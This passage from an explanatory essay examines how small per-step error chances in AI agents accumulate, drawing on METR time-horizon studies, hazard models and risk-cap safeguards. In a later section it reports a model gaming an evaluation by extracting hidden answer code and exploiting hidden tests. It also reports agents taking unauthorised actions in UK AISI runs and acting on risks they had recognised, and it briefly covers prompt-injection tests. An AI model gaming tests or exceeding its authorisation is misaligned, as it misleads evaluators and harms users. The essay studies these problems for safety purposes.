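The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for a higher success rate. The 80 percent horizon should be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, that gives 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close given the uncertainty. Ord also fitted his curve to the success rates of six agents and judged that it fit about as well overall as METR's, though his has one adjustable number and METR's has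 two. He had not compared them with a formal statistical test and called for one.

We would expect a constant hazard if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any of them ruins the whole. Ord takes the fit as indirect evidence that agents work this way and are poor at recovering from mistakes. People seem to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then predict about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. They may be better at correcting earlier errors. But the figures also combine people of different abilities, and the most able people may account for most of the successes on the longest tasks.

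### A falling chance of failure

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard against a more flexible model, the Weibull curve, which statisticians use for survival data. With the 50 percent horizon as the reference point, it is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t* ÷ *T*₅₀)^*κ*)

If *κ* is 1, this is Ord's model. If *κ* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If *κ* is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer the agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

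Hamilton found a *κ* below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but it didn't fall any faster than it did for weaker models. He warns that he estimated two related quantities from limited data, especially for older models, which mostly failed at the start.

This persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard, as he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He was convinced because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone wouldn't have convinced him, since a statistical model with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. A *κ* below 1 means that agents do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon, and worse on shorter ones. On a task ten times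 as long as the horizon, a constant hazard gives a 0.1 percent chance of success, a *κ* of 0.6 gives about 6 percent, and the human value of 0.37 gives about 20 percent.

However, the Weibull curve doesn't clearly fit the data better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 language models, and each fitted better for seven of them. A combined analysis slightly favored the logistic curve. Ord still slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data.

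### A test on Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite. If its hazard were constant, its 80 percent horizon would be 0.322 × 289, or about 93 minutes, but METR reported 27 minutes.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon, from a 50% horizon of 289 minutes |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes |
| Logistic with METR's average slope (*β* = 0.6) | 58 minutes |
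| Weibull with *κ* = 0.6, a typical value for AI agents | 44 minutes |
| Weibull with *κ* = 0.37, the value for people | 14 minutes |
| METR's reported figure | 27 minutes |

A hazard that falls at the usual rate for AI agents explains much, but not all, of the gap. Getting exactly 27 minutes would require a *κ* of about 0.48. Ord had expected Hamilton's analysis to find an unusually low, human-like *κ* for this model, but it was similar to that of other AI agents, and Ord says he is puzzled.

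Errors in METR's task lengths may account for some of the gap. If some tasks are really much longer or shorter than their stated length, the success rate will appear to fall more gradually with task length than it really does. METR (2026) expects such errors to make 80 percent horizons too short and the most capable models' 50 percent horizons too long. By one estimate, correcting for this could lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. A 30 percent cut would lower Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon to 202 minutes and the constant-hazard prediction of its 80 percent horizon to 65. A 60 percent cut would lower that prediction to 37 minutes, not far from the 27 reported.

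The 27-minute figure is also somewhat uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems. In that range, a small error in the estimated success rate can move the horizon by many minutes. The result for Claude Opus 4.5 is therefore weaker evidence against a constant hazard than the difference between 93 and 27 suggests.

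### Different tasks or different moments

METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. It doesn't track when agents fail during a task, although the word "hazard" suggests that it does. If some tasks are much easier than others of the same length, the combined curve can look like a falling hazard even if the hazard stays constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in his original essay.

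Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would succeed on about 72 percent of one-hour tasks and 29 percent of eight-hour tasks. An agent with the same one-hour success rate but a single constant hazard across all tasks would succeed on only 7 percent of eight-hour tasks. Someone who saw only the combined figures might conclude that the first agent becomes more reliable as it works, although its chance of failing in the next minute stays the same throughout each task.

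METR's results suggest that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts on the rest. A 50 percent success rate at that length therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks, rather than an even chance of success on each one.

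More recent figures show the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents on its own research tasks rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, then with a constant hazard the rate for the longer group would be the square of the rate for the shorter one. It would have been 5 percent in March and 21 percent in October, well below the actual figures. But success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Differences like these could produce the same pattern even if the hazard stayed constant during each task.

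Even if the hazard is constant within each task, three hours of verified success are some evidence that an agent's task is one of the easier ones, just as verified deletions counted in favor of the matching rule.

### Very short tasks, repeated

In METR's terms, deleting 500 records is a very short task done 500 times. METR likewise counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A long time horizon therefore doesn't show that the deletion agent can get through a long list safely. For that, the agent needs a very high success rate on a very short task, and METR's data provide little evidence about that rate.

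METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. A few badly designed tasks could also ruin the estimate. If 1 percent of a test's answer key is wrong, an agent that fails 1 percent of the time is hard to tell apart from one that never fails. Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to find out which curve is right at a failure rate of 0.01 percent.

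The choice of curve matters a great deal here. Suppose a person takes 30 seconds to decide whether one record is a duplicate, and the agent has a 50 percent horizon of 320 minutes, as Claude Opus 4.5 does on the newer suite. Suppose also that errors on different records are independent.

| Assumed curve | Chance of error per record | Total risk over 500 records |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.11% | 42% |
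| Logistic, *β* = 0.6 | 0.37% | 84% |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 1.4% | 99.9% |

All three curves give the agent an even chance of completing a 320-minute task. But with the same threshold of 1 in 100, an agent could ignore the chance of error in each deletion if it relied on either of the first two curves, though not if it relied on the third. Comparing two records may be much easier or harder than METR's shortest tasks, so these estimates aren't forecasts. They do show that we can learn very little about an agent's per-step chance of error on easy tasks from its performance on hard ones. Ord similarly calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain". On his reading of Hamilton's results, they are a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic curve.

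A company that wants to know the per-step chance would do better to test the agent on a few thousand of its own records.

### Errors that breed errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tracked step by step how language models' errors accumulate during a single task. They wanted to test carrying out a plan separately from making one, so they gave the models everything they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. On every turn it got one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

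Most of the models got the first step right essentially every time, but their accuracy fell quickly. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. If the chance of error had stayed as low as it was on the first step, accuracy would have remained high for much longer. A model that is 99 percent accurate at each step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without an error, and one that is 99.9 percent accurate has the same chance of finishing 693. The researchers use this arithmetic to argue that small gains in accuracy, which look like slowing progress on short tests, can make models capable of much longer tasks.

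The researchers then tested whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. They rewrote the record of a model's previous answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured the model's accuracy at the same later turn. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, and it affected larger models too. Task difficulty can't explain this result, because only the record changed, but it might explain the clustered errors that Rahman and colleagues found.

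The effect disappeared in models that reason at length before they answer, whose accuracy stayed about the same however many errors the researchers put in the record. These models could also carry out many more steps in a single turn, more than 1,000 for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Nearly all leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them than for the models that showed it most clearly. The experiment still gives a reason to doubt that hazards generally fall during a task, because models without reasoning became less reliable as they went on, even though every step was equally difficult. A mixture of easy and hard tasks is therefore a more likely explanation for at least some of the falling hazard in METR's data.

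### A million steps without an error

If a record of past errors makes new ones more likely, one solution is to keep that record away from the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They tested their system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Their system made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model.

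Each call to the model decided only one move. The model received the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow, but not the rest of the history. The system threw out any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since such answers tend to come from confused reasoning. It kept asking for the same move until one answer led every other by *k* votes, with *k* set to 3 in the full run.

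The voting explains how an unreliable model can produce a nearly perfect sequence. If each vote is right with probability *p*, votes are independent, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^*k*)

Suppose each vote has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong. Without voting, the chance of getting a million moves right is effectively zero. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the chance of a wrong move falls to about 8 in a billion, and the chance of any wrong move in the whole puzzle is about 0.8 percent. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

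This is good evidence that a large number of steps doesn't by itself make failure inevitable. But the puzzle is an unusually favorable case, because the model is given the exact position of every disk and the right strategy, and the rules never change. It doesn't have to rely on uncertain assumptions about the world, so its errors are all mistakes in carrying out instructions.

The deletion agent would benefit much less from voting. If it sometimes misreads a postcode, a second and third attempt will probably correct the mistake. But if two customers really share a name and postcode, every attempt will rely on the same misleading evidence and may well vote for the same wrong deletion. More votes might not help then, and the agent would need new evidence, such as the two order histories.

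### Failing a task and relying on a false premise

An agent can fail because it lacks a skill, loses track of what it has already done, or relies on a false premise without checking it. METR scores the result and not the reason for it, so an agent's time horizon doesn't measure how often it ignored a small chance of error that turned out to matter. A success doesn't show that the agent considered the risks either, because it may have ignored one and been lucky.

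Measuring this would require a record of what an agent assumed at each step, how strong its evidence was, and whether the assumption was true. The annotated failures that Wang and colleagues studied come closer to such a record than any time horizon does. But those runs had already failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents rely on unchecked assumptions without harm.

Most failures on METR's tasks are also harmless, such as a program not passing a test. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the measurements, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. The list describes the tasks as "unpunishing", meaning that few of them punish a single mistake. An agent that writes faulty code can often run it, see the problem and try again, but it can't undo the permanent deletion of the wrong record. It could therefore be less reliable at deletions than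 its success on coding tasks of the same length would suggest.

An agent can also reach the right result by doing something it shouldn't. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. A run like this might count as a success or a failure depending on the scoring, but the agent has done something unauthorised either way.

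### Rare behavior over many queries

Harmful acts may be so rare that a test of reasonable size never finds one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict, from a small test, whether a model answering vastly more queries would do something undesirable, such as helping someone synthesise a dangerous chemical or taking an action to gain power.

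For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that it produces the behavior, which may be far too small to show up in ordinary sampling. They focus on the highest of these probabilities because most of the danger in a large deployment comes from a few unusually risky queries. The highest probability tends to increase in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they can extend the trend beyond the test. Their forecasts worked for query volumes up to a thousand times larger than those in the test.

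The same problem can arise with customer records. Suppose 1 record in 10,000 contains an odd note that causes the agent to delete the record wrongly half the time, and the agent makes no other mistakes. A test on 1,000 records has about a 90 percent chance of including no such record, so the agent will probably get a perfect score. But if 1,000 copies of the agent delete 500 records each, they will encounter about 50 such records and wrongly delete about 25. Repetition is dangerous here because it exposes the agent to cases that the test left out, even though nearly every deletion is safe.

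The method assumes that the test queries resemble those users will send, and a forecast from ordinary queries could be much too low if some users deliberately search for dangerous ones. It also deals with separate queries rather than steps in one task, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

### Unsanctioned actions in tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has counted harmful steps more directly. In its 122 runs from July 2026, with safeguards off, it recorded 19 actions that nobody had authorised, all in 10 of the runs. So about 8 percent of the runs included at least one such action, and those runs averaged almost two.

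The 8 percent rate is not a good estimate of the chance that an agent will do something unsanctioned in ordinary use, because the tests ran without the safeguards that exist partly to prevent such actions. Testers also choose situations to find out what a model might do, so the runs aren't a random sample of customers' work. The rate in deployment could be much lower, though it could also be higher for a company that gives its agents broad access and little supervision. Even for the same tests, the result from 122 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 14 percent.

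The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs. If the actions had been independent and the runs similar, we would expect about 18 runs to include at least one. Either one unsanctioned action made another more likely, or some runs were riskier from the start.

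## Rules for checking and for limiting total risk

A natural rule for deciding which steps of an agent's long task to check is to skip any check that costs more than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $2,000, a correct one is worth $3, and the chance of error is still 1 in 1,000. The expected loss from each deletion is $2, so a $5 check on one record isn't worth it, even if the check never fails. The same is true for a longer list. Checking all 500 records would cost $2,500 and save $1,000 on average, and checking 5,000 would cost $25,000 and save $10,000.

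But some checks cover many records at once. Suppose the company can test the matching rule for $300, and fixing the faults this reveals would prevent 80 percent of the errors. For a single deletion, the test saves $1.60. For 500 deletions it saves $800, which is $500 more than it costs. In general, a check is worth making if

cost of the check < *n* · *r* · *p* · *L*

where *n* is the number of steps it covers, *r* is the share of errors it prevents, *p* is the per-step chance of error and *L* is the loss from one error. Here the test pays for itself if the list has at least 188 records. An agent that considers each record separately sets *n* to 1 every time, so it turns the test down 500 times.

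A small chance of error per step therefore stops being a good reason to skip a check when one check covers many steps, but it remains a good reason when every step needs its own. After the test, the $5 checks are even less worthwhile, because the expected loss per deletion has fallen to 40 cents. If the remaining errors are independent, there is still a 9.5 percent chance of at least one, but on these figures that risk is worth taking.

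An agent that works all this out accepts the chance of error rather than ignoring it. To ignore it, the agent would also have to skip the calculation, on the grounds that thinking takes time and effort. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, considers this the most promising defense of ignoring small probabilities, since a regulator with unlimited time and intelligence would have no use for a cutoff. But saving effort can't be enough to justify a cutoff, because tossing a coin would save even more. And a regulator that does a full analysis to decide whether a shortcut is worth taking has already done the work the shortcut was supposed to save.

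Adler's difficulty is less serious for a long run of similar decisions, because someone can analyse one typical record and apply the result to all 500. But this makes the cost of thinking a weaker excuse, since an hour of analysis at $50 comes to 10 cents a record.

### Sharing out a fixed total

A company might want a firmer limit than the cost rule gives, especially if its customers bear the losses. A *risk cap* is a limit on total risk that is divided among the steps of a task. If the cap is 1 percent and the task involves 500 deletions, an equal share is 1 in 50,000 per deletion. The agent may delete a record only if the chance of error, given its evidence at the time, is no higher than that share.

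The guarantee follows from the sum bound. Let *X*ₜ be 1 if deletion *t* is wrong and 0 if it is right. On a night with at least one error, the *X*s add up to 1 or more, and on any other night they add up to 0. Their average sum is therefore at least as large as the chance of an error somewhere. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, and the average of *X*ₜ is just the chance that deletion *t* is wrong. If *δ* is the cap and *δ*ₜ is the share for step *t*, then

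P(at least one error) ≤ P(error at step 1) + … + P(error at step *n*) ≤ *δ*₁ + … + *δ*ₙ ≤ *δ*

The proof doesn't require independence because it never multiplies probabilities. The agent may even choose its shares along the way, as long as they can never add up to more than the cap.

If the errors are independent, the bound is almost exact. For 500 chances of 1 in 50,000, the bound is 1 percent and the true total risk is 0.995 percent. If the errors have a common cause, the true total can be as low as 1 in 50,000, and the cap looks stricter than necessary. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) examines how much of this slack an operator can use. Errors that tend to happen together lower the total risk for a chain of steps but raise the risk that a set of backups will all fail. To rely on the lower risk for a chain, the operator has to demonstrate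 it by auditing steps jointly, and a small audit may be unable to certify a reduction that exists.

Some of that slack is useful, because equal shares of a 1 percent cap also keep the expected number of errors to 0.01, however the errors are related. An operator who loosened the shares because one wrong file would cause all the errors would lose that limit.

The shares don't have to be equal. In *chance-constrained planning*, a planner looks for the best plan whose probability of failure stays below a set limit, and it can allow more risk at steps where caution would worsen the plan most. The engineers Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams developed a method called iterative risk allocation. It starts with some division of the risk, such as equal shares, and makes a plan. It then moves unused risk to steps where the risk limit restricts the plan, plans again, and repeats the process.

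Suppose that halving the chance of error costs 1 cent for each of 400 records with a complete order history, and 50 cents for each of 100 old records with hardly any detail. Reducing the chance of error from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000 for every record costs about $305 and brings the total risk to 1 percent. The cheapest way to reach the same total is to give each record a share of the risk in proportion to the cost of halving its chance of error, because moving a little risk from one record to another then saves nothing. Each old record is allowed a chance of error of 1 in 10,800 and each of the others 1 in 540,000, which lowers the cost to about $208.

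If the agent doesn't know how long the list is, it can use shares that shrink quickly enough for their sum to stay within the cap *δ*. A suitable share for step *t* is 6*δ*/(π²*t*²), because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

| Deletion | Equal share among 500 | Shrinking share |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 164 |
| 10th | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 16,400 |
| 100th | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
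| 500th | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 41 million |

Lundgren and Stefánsson objected that applying a threshold globally requires a forecast that ordinary decision-makers can't make. The shrinking shares can be set without forecasting the number of steps, but they soon become very strict. From the 18th deletion onward they are stricter than equal shares would be, so the agent should deal with the doubtful records first.

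A cap can let the agent ignore some small chances again. Once someone has set the shares, the agent can ignore a chance within its share when deciding about a record, because the cap already accounts for it. But the cap may require more caution than the cost rule. If the only way to meet it were the $5 check on every record, the company would spend $2,500 to prevent $1,000 of expected losses. That makes sense only if the $2,000 figure leaves out something important, such as what the loss means to the customer.

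### Regulators who judge hazards one at a time

Government agencies faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Adler lists many American rules that compare a single hazard with a cutoff. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency considers tightening its standards for a carcinogenic air pollutant if the most exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer is above one in a million. The Food and Drug Administration has a similar limit for some food additives. But a person can be exposed to many pollutants and additives that each fall below their cutoff.

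*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in a National Academies volume, gives the example of drinking water containing hundreds of chemicals, none of which poses a cancer risk above 1 in 10 million a year. Together, 500 chemicals at that limit could pose a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 290 over 70 years. The chapter treats a single substance that reaches people through water, air and food as a smaller problem, because one or two routes usually account for most of the risk and the total is unlikely to be more than several times the risk from the largest route.

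Regulators can make each cutoff stricter when there are more hazards. According to the chapter, the FDA uses strict criteria to account for accumulation. Proposed cutoffs for radiation are typically higher than those for food additives because there are far fewer sources of radiation. Like a risk cap, but less formally, this approach divides a total risk among the expected number of hazards. Regulators can also add up the risks from everything that one factory emits, or everything in a town's drinking water. Still, the chapter concludes that the problem of combining risks "has not received sufficient attention". It also suggests describing negligible risks as too low a priority to regulate, rather than as acceptable. That wording suits repeated risks because regulators can reconsider a low-priority risk if it starts to add up.

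The rules for natural hazards also involve repetition, over years instead of chemicals. Adler notes that engineers have designed many levees to withstand the 100-year flood, which has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one larger flood is 26 percent over 30 years and 39.5 percent over 50. The 50-year figure is almost the same as the chance of a wrong deletion in the original batch of 500. Building codes often use the 475-year earthquake, which has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The 10 percent figure is more informative than the 475-year label for someone deciding how strong to make a building.

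Adler also warns that a regulator who ignores every unlikely outcome can distort even a single analysis, because those outcomes can add up. His example is a regulator who uses only the scientific models that most experts support, when the less popular models all predict a worse hazard.

### SafeCommit

Several research groups have recently tried to build limits on risk into AI agents. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) deals with agents that act on memories that may be out of date, incomplete or planted by an attacker. In the paper's example, an agent's memory lists a folder as disposable. Deleting the folder is safe if it is still temporary but harmful if someone has since used it for shared results.

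SafeCommit lets the agent act only if the action is safe under every interpretation that remains plausible. Otherwise, the agent looks for a harmless check, such as finding out who owns the folder, that would rule out the interpretations under which the action is unsafe. If no check is worth making, the agent waits, asks for approval or gives up.

*Conformal calibration* determines which interpretations remain plausible. The system scores each interpretation by how badly it fits the evidence. Using past cases in which the truth is known, it finds a cutoff that the true interpretation's score stays within about 95 percent of the time. In a new case, it drops any interpretation that scores worse than the cutoff. If new cases resemble the old ones, it drops the true interpretation at most 5 percent of the time. An action that is safe under all the remaining interpretations can be unsafe only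 if the true one is missing, so the chance of an unsafe action is also at most 5 percent.

This permits ignoring unlikely possibilities, but with a measured error rate. Akewar and Ranjan tested it in a simulator, in ten runs of 4,000 test cases each. The cases involved outdated, conflicting or planted memories, or permissions that had changed.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Checks per task |
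|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting interpretation | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0 |
| Make one random check if needed, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 0 |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.55 |

The comparison with random checks is the most informative, because it suggests that choosing the right check matters as well as making one. But the simulator was much simpler than real work. Each case had three to six possible interpretations, every check gave a reliable answer, and the researchers specified by hand which actions were safe. In the main test, the initial list always included the true interpretation. When the researchers left it off about 10 percent of the time, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 percent, because calibration can't add an interpretation that is missing from the list.

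The 5 percent limit applies to one action. At the 2.6 percent rate in the simulator, 500 independent actions would include 13 unsafe ones on average, and at least one unsafe action would be almost certain. Akewar and Ranjan recognise that calibrating each step doesn't give a tight guarantee for a whole mission. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the steps, using statistical methods that stay valid over time, or certifying again after every action that changes something.

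Dividing a risk budget among the actions would require far more data than the 2,000 past cases the researchers used to calibrate each run. Even if the system kept every interpretation that scored no worse than the worst true one in those cases, there would be up to a 1 in 2,001 chance that a new true interpretation scored worse. Over 500 actions, the sum bound guarantees only that the total risk is at most 25 percent. Guaranteeing at most 1 percent with equal shares would take about 50,000 past cases.

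### Limits on a whole run

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead calibrates on complete runs, so one night of deletions counts as one case. Errors within a run can depend on one another in any way, because the method measures only the risk of the whole run. It does assume that future runs resemble past ones. For a limit of 1 percent, this kind of calibration needs at least 99 past runs. At 500 deletions each, that is 49,500 deletions, so the operator saves hardly any work collecting data but doesn't have to divide the limit among the steps.

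*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one risk budget that shrinks as it works. Before each step, the system samples several possible results of the proposed action and scores how risky each one is. It then averages the worst scores, giving the most weight to the very worst. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action, returns to the state before it and tries a different one. After a few failed attempts, it gives a safe standard response and ends the task.

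The researchers tested this against attackers who hide instructions in an agent's inputs. Averaged over four language models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 77 to 45 percent when the attack was in the user's request, and from 49 to 30 percent when it was in material the agent retrieved. Removing the budget made the system much less safe, but that comparison removes the limit altogether, so it doesn't show how much better a shared budget is than equally strict limits on each step. The budget is measured in points from a risk scorer, not probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee any limit on the chance of an error.

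Other systems limit the rate of errors instead of the total. *CORA* (2026) lets users of an agent that operates a phone choose how often its actions may be harmful. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) controls the error rate among cases in which a model acts instead of abstaining. Its guarantee holds whenever the operator decides to stop and check, which is useful for a task of unknown length. A rate limit protects an operator from an agent that gets worse, but the number of errors it allows still grows with the number of actions. A limit of 1 in 1,000 allows an average of half an error over 500 actions and 500 errors over 500,000.

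Many safeguards in use assess only the proposed action. *DreamGuard* (2026) criticises them for not modelling how risk develops or how the action might affect later risks. Its own system tries to predict this, and in tests it intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3 percent of unsafe long runs. However, predicting a hazard several steps ahead is different from adding up small chances of error, and a system could be good at one and bad at the other.

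### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

A cap assumes that the agent will use what it knows about the risk. Tang, Li and colleagues tested this in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), using 328 records of agents taking risky actions in simulated tasks. They first asked models whether each situation was risky, describing it in general terms, such as deleting files without checking whether they were important. The models answered yes more than 98 percent of the time. Given the detailed record of the same events, they identified the risk in 78 percent of cases on average. When placed in the situation just before the risky step, they acted completely safely only 13 percent of the time.

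The researchers chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the last figure doesn't estimate how often agents behave safely in general. The models are also old by now. But the researchers compared the same situations in three forms, so the choice of cases can't easily explain the difference. These agents don't seem to have weighed the risk and accepted it, or to have followed any principle that let them ignore it. More capable models weren't clearly better at acting safely when they recognized a risk, and neither was a model trained to reason at length.

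A separate check helped more than a warning. Telling an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be careful raised its rate of safe behavior from 18 to 55 percent. The rate reached 80 percent when a second copy of the model reviewed each proposed action, using a general description of the situation. It is therefore probably better for something other than the acting agent to track the cap. But because the reviewer was the same model, it may miss some of the same risks.

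### How cautious the cap should be

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán ask whose attitude to risk an AI agent should have. It could copy its user's attitude, as a personal representative might, or its developers could set limits, as they do for a tool. When nobody knows what the user wants, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seatbelts, but not to make them late by repairing the seatbelts.

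Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that too much caution is always a safer mistake than too little. A client whose financial adviser is too cautious loses the chance of larger gains. They add that AI agents may make so many decisions that caution about each one stops making sense, much as Samuelson's colleague would refuse one bet but accept a hundred like it.

This is a good reason not to set a tight cap on modest losses that the company itself bears. It applies less well to customers' records, because a customer whose only record is gone gains nothing from the 499 correct deletions. Buchak's default seems right for risks like that.

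### When the cap stops the work

The most obvious objection to a cap is that it can stop an agent from doing useful work. With a 1 percent cap and a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per record, the agent reaches the cap after ten deletions. On the figures at the start of this section, the remaining 490 deletions are worth about a dollar each on average, so stopping costs the company about $490. In tests by Pan and colleagues, smaller risk budgets blocked more dangerous steps but also rejected more harmless ones.

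But an agent that reaches the limit can pause and look for better evidence instead of ending the task. In the SafeCommit simulator, an agent that couldn't make any checks held back in 53 percent of cases, while one that could make a single check held back in only 2.4 percent, with almost no increase in unsafe actions. Real checks will be less reliable than simulated ones, but the test shows that agents can hold back largely because they have no way to resolve a doubt.

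The agent could also replace an irreversible action with a reversible one. Suppose it moves each record to a recoverable folder for 30 days, and the company notices 98 percent of the mistakes in that time. The chance of permanently losing a real customer's record falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000 per record, which is exactly each record's equal share of the cap. Someone can also review all 500 records together before the company empties the folder. The company still has to look for mistakes, because the folder doesn't help if they go unnoticed.

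Asking a person to approve actions is harder to do well over a long sequence. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the test driver of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The driver had completed the same route more than 70 times, and the car gave an audible warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact. American accident investigators described the driver's distraction as typical of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Someone who has to approve 500 deletions one by one will probably stop reading them. Asking that person a single question about the batch would be better, such as whether the matching rule should ignore dates of birth.

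### Splitting the task

A cap on each task is easy to evade, even by accident, because someone has to decide where each task begins and ends. Fifty tasks of ten deletions each stay within a 1 percent cap, but together they have the original total risk of 39.4 percent. A cap on something the agent can't divide, such as the customer database, avoids this problem. The risk from every task and every copy of the agent then counts toward the same cap, and a separate program tracks the total. Regulators do something similar when they add up all the pollution from one factory.

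This makes splitting pointless, but the company will eventually want to renew the balance. If it allows a fresh 1 percent every quarter, and the quarters are independent, the total risk over ten years can reach 33 percent. A cap that renews limits only the rate of risk. To make an informed choice of rate, the company has to work out the total risk over the years that the database will be in use.

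### Caps on estimated chances

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the agent's risk estimates. If the true chance of error is ten times the agent's estimate at every step, a 1 percent cap allows a total risk of almost 10 percent. An agent that chooses records to delete because their estimated risk is low will tend to choose those whose risk it has underestimated, so its estimates may be accurate on average across all records but too low for the ones it deletes.

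Very small shares of the total risk make this worse, because hardly anyone has the evidence to support them. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of error is below 1 in 50,000, a company would need to check about 150,000 independent deletions without finding a mistake, which is impractical for a batch of 500.

The company can at least add the chance that its estimates are badly wrong to the total, as with the possibly flawed audit. If that chance is 1 percent, tightening the cap from 1 to 0.1 percent lowers the limit on the total risk only from 2 to 1.1 percent.

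Some precautions hardly depend on an estimate of the error rate. A complete backup protects the customers whether the matching rule is wrong once in 1,000 records or once in ten, and a strict limit on how many records the agent can delete in an hour gives people time to notice a problem. But a backup cannot undo an email or a payment, so for actions like these the company has to rely on the estimate or have someone check before the agent acts.
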